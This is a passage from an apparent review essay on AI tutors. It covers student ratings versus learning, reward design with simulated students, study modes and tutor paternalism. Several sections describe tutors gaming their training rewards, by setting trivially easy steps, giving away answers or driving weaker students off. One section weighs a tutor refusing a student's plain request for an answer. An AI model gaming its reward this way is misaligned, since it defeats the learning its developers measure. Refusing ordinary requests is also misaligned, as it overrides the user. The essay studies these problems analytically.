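Students who were asked about the AI itself were much more positive. In a separate survey of the classes that used it, students who said the AI aids had improved the educational experience outnumbered those who said the aids had worsened it by 16 to 1. Only 41 percent of students replied, and those who disliked the AI may have been less likely to do so. Students who said it had improved the experience also agreed more strongly that they had learned a lot (4.18 out of 5, versus 3.35 for those who said the opposite). The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether the students who praised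 the AI were the ones whose exam scores rose.

Many of the students liked practice, a method that works. Of the 1,414 who said what they valued about the AI, 49 percent mentioned practice and preparing for exams. Of the 1,157 who suggested improvements, 23 percent asked for harder or more varied practice questions. Learners in the older experiments often preferred rereading to testing themselves, but they had no course grade at stake. A student with an exam coming up has an obvious reason to want questions like the ones on it.

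### A tutor that took longer but felt easier

Asher and colleagues' version of an AI tutor answered every mistake with more questions. They predicted that people would find this took more effort, which learners often dislike, and that they would learn no more from it.

They recruited 400 adults online who could not yet turn a description of a fence into an equation. One problem was about a dog daycare with 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. The answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each of three such problems, one group saw only the correct answer. A second group also read a standard explanation, and a third also read an explanation that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote about their mistake.

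The fourth group talked to the same model, which asked questions meant to lead them to the answer (Socratic tutoring). When one participant left out the entire side with the gate, the tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate, and then whether the gate took up the whole side or only part of it. If someone was still stuck after six replies, the tutor gave the answer.

The Socratic group spent 13.3 minutes on the three problems, while the groups that read explanations spent about seven. The table compares the Socratic group with those groups.

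| Measure | Difference for Socratic tutoring, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Test on the practised skills, straight afterwards | +0.24 |
| Feeling well prepared for the test | +0.52 |
| Rating of how helpful the feedback was | +0.34 |
| Feeling that practice was draining or took too much effort | −0.38 |
| Frustration | −0.39 |

So both of the researchers' predictions were wrong. The learning result is the least certain, with a p-value of .048, just under the usual threshold of .05. The difference was nine percentage points on harder versions of the three practice problems. The Socratic group did no better on two further questions, one about a fence with a missing side and one that combined several complications. The other groups might also have caught up with another six minutes of practice.

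The ratings suggest that people don't always take effort as a sign of poor learning, possibly because their effort usually succeeded here. People in the Socratic group made 206 mistakes, and the tutor led them to the right answer after 131. Those who corrected more of their mistakes found the session less frustrating and did better on the test. Some of them may have just been better at mathematics, but the pattern fits Asher and colleagues' view that people mind difficulty less when it ends in success.

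Learners may have rated ordinary explanations more highly than the effect on their learning justified. People who got any kind of explanation, including the Socratic group, rated the feedback 0.45 standard deviations more helpful than people who saw only the correct answer. By the reported figures, the two groups that only read explanations rated it about 0.34 standard deviations more helpful than the answer-only group did, but scored only about 0.1 higher on the test of practised skills. That difference in scores could easily be chance, though the margin of error is just wide enough to allow for a learning gain as large as the difference in ratings.

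People may also like a tutor that steps in but be unwilling to ask for its help. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial in 18 middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that students have to ask for help. The typical student used it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made mistakes. In Asher's Socratic group, the tutor started a conversation after every answer, so students did not choose whether to use it.

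### What experts prefer in a tutor

If learners cannot reliably judge teaching, developers could ask teachers instead. Northcutt and colleagues compared experts' opinions of AI tutors with how much students learned from them. The 2,383 participants took a 27-question GRE practice section, spent an hour being tutored or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second version of the test. Some used one of 13 AI tutors, each a language model with a short set of instructions. Others had a video call with a human tutor who had either written GRE questions for a testing company or taught for at least five years.

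Compared with students who watched the videos, those with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more and those with human tutors gained 7.0 points more. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring are equivalent, but their definition of equivalence allowed a difference of up to 4.1 points, which is more than half of the human tutors' advantage over the videos. In the verbal section, human tutors were about two points ahead of AI tutors, and the researchers could not establish equivalence.

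Another 51 experts compared pairs of lesson plans without knowing which model had written them. They tended to prefer those from Anthropic's models, especially the Opus models. The researchers also checked every tutoring conversation for six features that earlier research associates with good teaching, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. They used a simple program that looked for certain words and patterns. Each tutor's score is the share of its sessions in which a feature appeared, averaged over the six features.

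The experts' scores appear only in graphs, but the reported numbers let us compare conversation scores with learning gains for 12 AI tutors. Here are the three AI tutors with the highest conversation scores, the three with the lowest, and the human tutors.

| Tutor | Conversation score (out of 100) | Learning gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89 | 12.6 |
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87 | 16.0 |
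| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 86 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66 | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61 | 14.9 |

Opus 5 ranked first of the 12 AI tutors for conversation but tenth for learning. Across all 12, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.01, so a developer could not have used the conversation scores to pick the tutors whose students learned the most. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, ranked eighth on both measures and still passed the test for equivalence with human tutors.

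The study could not reliably tell the AI tutors apart by how much students learned, so this result doesn't show that good teaching makes no difference. If all 12 were equally good, chance alone would give their average gains a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the actual figure is 1.3. Even a perfect judge of teaching could have predicted little of that variation. The conversation scores are also crude. Human tutors came last partly because the program rarely found them asking students to attempt a problem early on, and the researchers warn that the same rules may work differently for speech and typed chat.

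The experts did notice real differences in quality. Students could object when a tutor marked their answer to a practice problem wrong or when they thought the answer key was mistaken. They objected less often to the tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred (rank correlation 0.77). In mathematics, students objected to about 11 percent of the answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any tutor, but its students gained 13.0 points overall, about as much as those with Opus 5.

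Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped make up for weaker teaching. In the mathematics sessions, students sent more messages when replies came faster, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems gained more. However, stronger or keener students may both solve more problems and learn more. Across the 12 tutors, average reply time had almost no correlation with learning. The study measured all gains with a test straight after the tutoring, so the ranking doesn't reflect how long students remember the lessons.

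### What a helpfulness rating measures

Students' ratings of an AI tutor's feedback may depend mostly on whether the feedback solved their immediate problem. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, studied 10,235 programs that students submitted in an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a program failed a test, an AI tutor wrote a comment, which the student could rate before submitting a new version. The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the 2025 tutor began by looking for common misconceptions in the student's code.

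The researchers had a language model judge the teaching quality of each comment on eight features, including whether the comment located the mistake and avoided giving away the answer. The model also measured engagement by comparing the student's programs before and after the comment. If a student acted on three of a comment's four sentences, two of them correctly, the comment would score 75 percent for use and 67 percent for success.

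Students' ratings of helpfulness were more closely related to engagement than to teaching quality. One reason may be that teaching quality varied little, since both tutors met the standard for each teaching feature in at least 88 percent of comments. Engagement varied more. Across the five assignments, students acted on 64 to 74 percent of the first tutor's sentences and 81 to 86 percent of the second's.

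The rating scale also made it likely that ratings would be linked to success. Its top option was "helpful, all fixed", and the next was for comments that had helped but not fixed everything, so students were partly reporting whether their program now worked. Niousha and colleagues did not measure learning and don't claim that the ratings reflect it. If a developer trained a tutor on such ratings, a comment that gave the student the correct code might score very well. These data can't show how students would rate such comments, because both tutors rarely gave away answers.

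The studies of AI tutors differ in how close their questions come to the votes that developers collect.

| Study | What students judged | Had they tried the alternatives? | When they took the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | Usefulness, own confidence | Yes | Same session |
| Asher and colleagues | Helpfulness, effort, own readiness | No | Same session |
| Zhao and colleagues | Satisfaction and quality of feedback | No | Same session |
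| Northcutt and colleagues | Helpfulness | No | Same session |
| Niousha and colleagues | Helpfulness | No | No test |
| Li and colleagues | Satisfaction with the course or instructor | No | Exams during the course |
| Bergh and Vassar | Effort, difficulty, ownership | No | Same session and 48 hours later |

Only Yong's 12 students tried several aids and said which they preferred. Bergh and Vassar gave the only test at a fixed delay but did not ask about preferences. So none of these studies shows whether students prefer the AI tutor that helps them remember more when tested days later.

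Data published by Northcutt and colleagues could help answer the shorter-term question. Just before the second test, they asked students how helpful the AI tutor had been, so anyone could calculate how closely the ratings from 2,139 sessions match the learning gains. As in the flashcard study, differences in how generously students rate would add noise to the result. A design like Planorama's could test whether students can pick the better of two explanations.

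## 2025 to 2026: training AI tutors on learning instead of approval

If students' ratings are a poor guide to what they learn, developers could train a tutor on what students can do after the lesson. The obvious reward is a later test score, but training takes thousands of scored conversations, more than most schools could supply. Most researchers have therefore used substitutes, such as experts' criteria for good teaching or the answers of simulated students.

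*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Seventy-seven evaluated teaching quality, but only ten measured whether people learned, and only one of those ten tested transfer or delayed retention.

### Rubrics and predicted answers

Training on a rubric, a list of criteria for good teaching, replaces the learner's approval with that of an expert or a language model standing in for one. In *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads a whole conversation between the tutor and a simulated student, then scores the tutor on eight criteria, including accuracy, emotional support and not giving away the answer. The reward does not depend on whether the student can solve problems afterwards.

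The judge model's choices matched those of experienced teachers on 82 percent of 300 pairs of conversations. Training raised the tutor's average score from 69 to 84 out of 100, as judged by a different language model. Teachers who didn't know which tutor was which preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one 66 percent of the time, counting ties as half. However, they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor. Chang and colleagues did not test whether students learned more.

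Reinforcement learning also made the conversations longer, from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds on average, until the researchers added a penalty for extra rounds. In *TeachLM*, by contrast, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) count longer conversations as a success. They trained a model on 100,000 hours of real tutoring and report that its conversations had 50 percent more turns and that students talked twice as much. Whether longer conversations are better depends on what students learn from them, which neither team measured.

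A reward closer to learning is whether the student gets the next step right. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues collected several possible tutor replies at each point in conversations about maths problems. One model predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly after each reply, and GPT-4o scored the reply against a rubric. They averaged the two into a single score, much as SMART's combined signal did for mnemonics, and used DPO to train a small model on pairs of replies with clearly different scores.

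The predicted chance of a correct answer was 65 percent after the trained model's replies, 49 percent after GPT-4o's and 45 percent after human tutors'. The trained model achieved this mainly by setting easier tasks. In one conversation, a student has to find the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total. The trained model asked the student to divide 50 by 2. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 59 percent after GPT-4o's reply and 84 percent after the trained model's, and both replies got full marks on the rubric.

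Small steps can be good teaching, but a tutor can also earn this reward with questions too easy to teach anything. The predictions are uncertain because the researchers checked them on conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the student. Two university students also ranked replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer. On average they ranked the trained model first, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (correlation 0.06). People may be no better at predicting someone else's next answer than at predicting their own learning.

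### One training step with a simulated student

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) test a simulated student after the whole conversation. The tutor is a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another, Llama-3.1-8B, plays the student.

A training step starts with a maths problem that the student model solves on its own between 1 and 60 percent of the time. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations about it, each with at most 16 turns. After each conversation, the student model tries the problem several times, and its share of correct answers is the success rate. A third model then checks whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. If both checks pass, the reward is the success rate. If either fails, the researchers subtract a penalty, λ:

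reward = success rate − λ

The step ends by updating the tutor with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. The update makes the tutor more likely to write replies like those in conversations with a positive result, and less likely to write replies like those in conversations with a negative one.

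In this invented example, the tutor gives the answer away in three conversations, asks useful questions in three and is vague in two.

| What the tutor did | Success rate | Reward and result, λ = 0 | Reward and result, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the answer | 100% | 1.00, +1.16 | 0.25, −0.35 |
| Asked useful questions | 50% | 0.50, −0.25 | 0.50, +1.20 |
| Was vague | 10% | 0.10, −1.37 | 0.10, −1.28 |

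Without a penalty, the update favours giving the answer and discourages useful questions. With a penalty of 0.75, it does the reverse.

The result applies equally to everything the tutor wrote in a conversation. If the tutor asked one excellent question and made one confusing remark, the update strengthens or weakens both. Training can separate their effects only with many more conversations in which the two don't always occur together. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

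The real results resembled the invented ones.

| Tutor | Rise in the simulated student's success | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a model in place of real students, and they note that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test on new problems. Their measure is closer to performance than to learning, because the student model's parameters never change and it answers with the whole conversation in its context.

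### Taking the notes away

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. After the conversation, their student model gets a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. The researchers also hide everything the tutor wrote, so the student model sees only its own side of the conversation. When its success rate rises, the gain is the share of the possible improvement that it made:

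gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A rise from 20 to 40 percent gives a reward of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the tutor says something false or gives the solution, the conversation gets a fixed penalty instead. The researchers also reduce positive rewards when the tutor uses too many words.

The new test alone did not stop the tutor from giving answers away, even though the old answer no longer helped. Without the penalties, the smallest tutor gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations, compared with 31 percent with them. The student model's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Without the penalties, giving the answer away neither raised nor lowered the tutor's reward, so training did little to discourage it. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact figures could change in another run.

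The simulated gain also differs little between good and bad tutors. Two older tutors that gave away the solution in 83 and 93 percent of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while the good tutors produced gains of 0.19 to 0.29. Much of the gain apparently comes from the student model's own attempts.

Training raised the largest tutor's requests for students to justify an answer from 9 to 22 percent of its teaching moves, although the reward didn't explicitly include them. But the tutor stopped assigning independent work. The test came right after a single problem, so practice that would help with later problems didn't increase the reward. Independent work resembles the self-testing that helped Roediger and Karpicke's students remember more a week later, so this reward may have removed one of the better-supported teaching methods.

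Macina and colleagues tested the tutors using language models as students and judges, and using records of earlier human conversations. They did not have the tutors teach real students.

### Simulators built from real learners' records

The value of such training depends on how closely the simulated student resembles a person. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with students in real maths tutoring. Models only told to act like students did poorly, while those trained on examples did much better but were still limited.

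*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built simulators from the records of real chess players, language learners and maths students. In chess, the simulators predicted a particular player's move 51 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4, asked to imitate the player, did so 23 percent of the time. When given a tutor's advice, the simulators switched to the recommended move 91 percent of the time.

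The second figure doesn't show how real players would react to the chess advice, because a language model wrote the advice and a chess engine supplied the "corrected" move. A simulator scores highest on this measure if it always takes good advice, which few people do.

The researchers then trained a chess tutor, rewarding it when a simulated player's move improved. Competitive players found no misleading factual error in 90.5 percent of its responses, compared with 75.7 percent before this training and 71.6 percent for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player. Yang and colleagues credit their better simulated player. But their reward also checked for mistakes about the board and assessed teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 reward did not, and these additions may explain much of the difference. The final evaluation again relied on expert approval, and nobody tested whether the tutor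 improved anyone's chess.

### Five months in ten high schools

A few studies have tested AI systems trained by reinforcement learning with real students as participants. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, trained a program to decide when students could use an AI tool while studying a text. In a laboratory study with 105 university students, those with timed access did better on a later test than those with unlimited access. The program's reward was based on theories of learning, not on students' scores.

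The largest test took place in Taipei in 2025. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course that enrolled 1,047 students from ten high schools. Everyone had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until a student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. One group got practice problems in a fixed sequence in each module, from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

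In each module, the algorithm estimated each student's starting level, the highest level they could reach with practice, and how fast they learned. After every problem, it updated these estimates using a language model's judgments of how many serious attempts the student had made and the quality of their conversation with the chatbot. It then simulated many sequences of difficulty levels, picked the one with the best predicted result, and assigned a problem at the first level in that sequence.

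So the system learned about the students and adjusted the problems, but it did not train the chatbot to teach better. It also did not learn from the final exam, which students took after the algorithm had finished adjusting the problems. The exam only showed whether the algorithm's predictions had been useful.

Students took the exam on paper, without digital devices. The adaptive group scored 0.156 standard deviations higher, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.01 to 0.30. The difference was 0.215 standard deviations among beginners and almost zero (0.008) among students who already knew some Python. Chung and colleagues say the overall gain could equal six to nine months of schooling. That conversion uses estimates of how much students in whole school systems learn in a year, which are a poor basis for measuring progress in a first programming course.

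Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. In a mediation analysis like the one in the bird study, this extra engagement accounted for nearly all of the gain. Engagement was not randomly assigned, so the analysis can't prove that it caused the higher scores. If it did, the algorithm helped mainly by getting students to practise longer, and it is unclear whether they learned more per hour.

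### How many students does a comparison need?

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two finished tutors leads to higher scores on a later test, and the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, a little more than in Taipei. With n students per tutor, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations.

By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get such a result 80 percent of the time (80 percent power), the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. So

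0.2 = 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × (2.80/0.2)² = 392

The developer needs about 400 students per tutor. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Students needed per tutor |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | about 400 |
| 0.1 | about 1,600 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 |

The Taipei study fits this formula. If its 770 analysed students were split evenly, the standard error would be 0.072, which is the figure the researchers report. A study of that size would detect a true difference of 0.15 only slightly more than half the time.

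If a test before the course has a correlation of 0.7 with the final test, adjusting for it cuts the number needed from 400 students per tutor to about 200. If the same share of students left the analysis as in Taipei, the developer would have to start with about 540 per tutor to end with 400. Randomising whole classes, as in Li's trial, also raises the number needed.

### Quick signals and slow ones

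Training needs far more comparisons than this. One pass through Dinucu-Jianu's 10,000 training problems takes 80,000 conversations, each scored as soon as it ends. With real students, the same pass would take 80,000 lessons, each followed by a test a week later.

Delayed scores are also harder to trace to a particular reply. A student's score next week depends on dozens of replies, and on sleep, homework and other lessons. If one kind of reply raises the score by 0.02 standard deviations, detecting the effect would take about 39,000 students per version, as the table shows. A model that predicts the student's next answer can score each reply immediately, but the tutor can raise that score by asking easier questions, as Scarlatos's did. Adak and colleagues describe the same trade-off: frequent rewards are easy to train on but easy to exploit, while delayed results measure learning more closely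 but are noisier.

One compromise is to train a tutor on quick signals, then check it with a slow test. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports such a test of LearnLM, a model Google trained to teach well. The trial involved 165 students in five British secondary schools. Students who had LearnLM's help solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for those who had only human tutors. The trial did not include the same model without this training, so we can't tell whether the training helped.

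A developer could also use such trials to check whether tutors with higher simulated gains produce higher scores in real students. If they don't, more training on simulated gains is unlikely to help, just as selecting mnemonics by approval does little for learning when approval and learning are barely related.

### When the score rises and learning does not

Any measure of teaching can become less useful once developers train on it. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports that training a tutor to score higher on a measure of teaching quality made its tutoring worse. The study compared a model trained to maximise the measure at every decision with one trained on gentler corrections and an untrained model. Educators rated some of the outputs but not the untrained model's, so their ratings can't show whether training made the tutoring worse.

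Test scores can have the same flaw. A tutor trained on problems that differ only in their numbers could drill students in one procedure that fails on any other kind of problem. Developers can check for this kind of teaching to the test with problems that the tutor has never been rewarded for. If they keep retraining the tutor until it passes the same final trial, that trial becomes part of the training too.

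Simulated students may not show which gains fade. In Dinucu-Jianu's and Macina's systems, the student model retains everything from the lesson until the test, except what the researchers hide from it. Spacing helps people partly because they forget between sessions, so training with a student that doesn't forget gives a tutor no incentive to use spacing. Yang and colleagues leave forgetting to future work. The Taipei exam tested retention better because it covered months of material, but no later exam measured how much students still knew after the course.

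Simulated students also can't get discouraged and quit, as real students can. Macina's tutor therefore wasn't penalized for rarely offering encouragement, either before or after training. The Taipei analysis left out 277 of the 1,047 students, some because they had dropped out and others for reasons such as suspected cheating. The two groups lost similar numbers of students, but could still have lost different kinds.

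A tutor can look better than it is if weaker students stop using it. Suppose 80 students would score 70 on an exam and 20 would score 40, for an average of 64. If a demanding tutor drives away the 20 weaker students, the average among those who remain rises to 70, although nobody has learned more. A developer who trained on that average would reward the tutor for driving students away. Testing everyone who started, including those who quit, avoids this problem.

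## 2025 to 2026: when a model should follow a learner's stated wish

A developer who could train an AI tutor on later test scores would still have to decide what it should do when a student asks for something that will probably lower those scores. For example, the student may want the answer instead of another hint, or a funny memory aid instead of one that works better.

One view is that the tutor should do as she asks. Learners decide what they are studying for, and remembering as much as possible is only one of their goals. They may also want to finish an assignment, enjoy an evening with a new language or get enough sleep. A tutor is paternalistic if it overrides the student's decision and withholds an answer for what it takes to be her own good.

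The opposing view is that when a student wants to pass an exam, her request for help is a request for help passing it. A tutor that gives her whatever feels most helpful may do what she literally asked and still not help her pass.

### Ends and means

These views conflict less if we separate a student's goal from her beliefs about how to reach it. If she wants to pass Friday's chemistry exam and thinks rereading her notes is the best way to do that, an experiment can show that she is wrong about rereading. The experiments on recall are evidence that learners are often wrong about how to reach their goals, but no experiment can show that someone ought to care more about chemistry and less about sleep.

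Many requests mix a belief about what helps recall with a personal preference. A student who asks for the Franklin aid may expect to remember "benevolent" better with it, or she may just like it more. The tutor can often find out which by asking.

The learner also knows better than the tutor what she would have to give up to use a method. When Rea and colleagues asked students why they did not quiz themselves more, the most common answer was time. If self-testing would earn a student three more marks but take two hours from her sleep, she can turn it down without being wrong about how well it works.

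Average results also may not hold for everyone. In Kornell and Bjork's main experiment, 22 percent of the students did at least as well with blocking as with interleaving. Some were probably lucky on the test. Still, a tutor that knows only the average can't be certain that a particular student is wrong about which method works better for her.

### Why choices may not reveal goals

A developer might try to learn students' goals by watching what they choose. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) explains how this can fail. In Shirali's model, an algorithm keeps offering items to a user. A deliberate process ("system 2") decides whether she opens each item, and an impulsive one ("system 1") determines how long she stays. An earlier model by Kleinberg and colleagues is a special case in which she is equally likely to stop at every step.

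A user has inconsistent preferences if the items that hold her attention longest are not the ones that benefit her most. Shirali points out that developers who train language models with the Bradley-Terry formula assume people's preferences are consistent.

Consider an invented study app that maximises the minutes students spend on it. It can offer a student either videos or practice questions. Once she opens a video she watches for 20 minutes on average, but she stops after five minutes of questions, although the questions do her more good. If she always opens whatever the app offers, it will offer videos. If she opens only a fraction f of the videos, each one offered brings the app 20f minutes on average, compared with five for a set of questions. The app therefore does better with questions only if

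f < 5/20 = 0.25

She has to turn down more than three videos in four, and each time she loses whatever she would have learned from the video.

In the full model, the algorithm also uses information about other users, so a student has more difficulty steering it if most other users do benefit more from videos. Shirali shows that users who plan far enough ahead can steer the algorithm towards what benefits them, while it steers the others towards what keeps them engaged. Users don't have to plan as far ahead if they have a button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press. These are mathematical results about an idealised algorithm that can infer how its users behave, and Shirali did not test them on people.

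Shirali's model describes a tempted user, who knows which item is better for her but has trouble choosing it. Most of the students in Kornell and Bjork's painting experiments were instead mistaken, because they believed that the worse method was at least as good as the better one. A disinterest button would help a tempted student, but a mistaken student might press it whenever the app offered her practice questions.

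### What developers have built

Chatbot companies have responded mainly by adding a separate mode for studying. Anthropic introduced a "Learning mode" for Claude in April 2025 (The Verge Today). In July, OpenAI announced a ChatGPT mode that gives step-by-step guidance "instead of quick answers" (*Introducing study mode*, 2025). OpenAI's head of education, Leah Belsky, told reporters that "learning requires friction" (Langreo, 2025). Google then added a mode to Gemini that asks probing, open-ended questions (*Guided Learning in Gemini*).

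Students decide whether to accept that friction. *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* (Engadget) reports that Guided Learning is a switch in the text box. *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (Axios, 2025) reports that when students ask for an answer in study mode, ChatGPT reminds them that they will learn more by working it out. Students can still turn study mode off at any point in the conversation.

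A student who turns the mode on tells the company that she wants to learn and leaves the method to the tutor. But she can turn it off when the questions feel hardest, which is also when she is most likely to conclude they aren't teaching her anything.

Few students say they want a tutor that only asks questions. *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning* (Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar, 2026) surveyed students in an introductory physics course at Purdue University. Nearly 1,200 students did an online activity about waves, and first chose how they wanted its chatbot to behave.

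| Preferred behaviour | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Guide me first, but give me the answer if I stay stuck | 52% |
| Give me the answer directly | 39.6% |
| Only guide me with hints and questions | 7.6% |

The most popular option resembles the Socratic tutor in Asher's study. Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar recommend this design, but their survey can't show that it teaches best.

The students who wanted direct answers may not have been wrong about how people learn. They received extra credit for taking part, and the activity did not count towards their course assessment, so finishing quickly was a sensible goal. On a questionnaire about the nature of physics and how people learn it, they scored 67.9 percent on average, compared with 69.7 percent for those who wanted guidance first. That difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running several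 tests.

OpenAI at first ran study mode through written instructions to the model. *Introducing study mode* says OpenAI plans to train the behaviour into its main models after learning what works "through iteration and student feedback". If that feedback is mostly ratings, OpenAI could end up training on students' stated preferences again. Three months before announcing study mode, it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that users had rated well.

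Google's later study notebooks make more use of a student's results. According to Google's *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning*, a student states a learning goal and takes a quiz that shows what she needs to work on. Gemini then plans lessons towards that goal and adjusts them based on her later quiz results. But a quiz taken soon after a lesson measures short-term performance, so the notebooks could still favour lessons whose effects fade.

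### What the companies' principles imply

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave; OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should rank instructions by who gave them, and that users can override many default behaviours. One reason it gives is that "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". OpenAI also promises to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site".

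On these principles, a tutor may start with questions, but it should normally give the answer to a student who plainly asks for it. A school can still have its tutor withhold answers to homework, because instructions from the developer who set up the tutor outrank the student's. The school can justify this by the purpose of the homework, without claiming to know each student's interests better than the student does.

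OpenAI has also written about reliance, though mainly the emotional kind. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a section added in October 2025 that discourages language that could lead to isolation or "emotional reliance on the assistant". The section's examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness, which are different problems from a student no longer being able to solve an equation without ChatGPT.

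The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* comes closer to that problem. It asks Claude to respect people's autonomy while caring about their long-term wellbeing, and treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The right answer therefore depends on the person's goals. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve probably does. Claude still has to guess what a person would endorse on reflection, and could mistake Anthropic's idea of a good student for the student's own.

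Both documents describe how models are meant to behave, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded all the answers, including its own. The prompts ranged from safety to writing style, so these figures don't measure how well the models treat students.

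### Tutors that learn a student's favourite style

A tutor can also try to work out how each student likes to learn, without waiting for a request. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) describe a system they built that chooses among six teaching styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples, analogies and Socratic questions. For each question, it shows a student two answers in different styles and records which she picks. It uses her choices and those of earlier students to select the next pair.

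In tests where language models played the students, the system's answers fell short of the best achievable match to the students' preferences by 44 to 48 percent less than with random pairs. Puech and colleagues warn that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best. They recommend that tutors also measure learning, and that students be able to see and change the style they get.

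In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor to choose, after each reply from a simulated student, whether to explain directly or ask a question. In one example, a student complains about hearing facts again and asks for "a real question", and the tutor responds with a problem about a car's acceleration. When the simulated students' preferences changed partway through a lesson, 76.7 percent of their replies contained no objection, compared with 79.2 percent for a version of the tutor given advance information about the change. Shen and colleagues state that this satisfaction is not evidence that people would learn.

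In research with real users, it is hard to tell what a preference for a style means. Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, had 41 university instructors use two chatbots that gave advice on teaching. The instructors engaged more with the one that asked questions, but when they wanted guidance they could act on, they preferred the one that gave long, detailed suggestions. A developer's choice of chatbot would therefore depend on whether it measured engagement or this preference. The chatbots also ran on different language models, so the results may not be due to style.

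A student's preference can affect how much she learns by changing how much she studies, even though, as with learning styles, her favourite format may not help her remember more. Suppose she learns 10 words per session with a tutor she likes and 12 with one she finds tiresome. If she attends six sessions with the first and four with the second, she learns 60 words from the first and 48 from the second. A developer who tested both tutors over a single session would choose the wrong one for her.

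### The night before the exam

Suppose a student has a chemistry exam at nine in the morning. At ten the night before, she is working through practice problems and has to find how much table salt she needs for half a litre of a 2-molar solution. She asks the tutor for the answer.

**The tutor complies.** It tells her she needs one mole of salt, about 58 grams, and shows the calculation. She may only want to check her own result, or have five more topics to cover before bed. If she has no idea how to begin, a worked solution may help her more than a quiz she would fail.

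The objection is that the solution will look easy as she reads it, but in the exam she will have to produce one herself. If she asked because she thinks reading solutions is the best preparation, the tutor has probably left a mistake uncorrected.

**The tutor refuses and quizzes her.** It asks how many moles there are in half a litre and won't continue until she tries to answer. She could learn more this way, and she might score higher on her exam.

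However, the tutor would be overruling her on uncertain evidence. In Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment, self-testing beat rereading after two days but not after five minutes, and her exam is 11 hours away. The experiment also tested recall of prose passages, while her exam involves calculations. The tutor doesn't know how tired she is or whether she has already spent half an hour on the problem. And she can get the answer from another chatbot in seconds, in which case the refusal has only delayed her.

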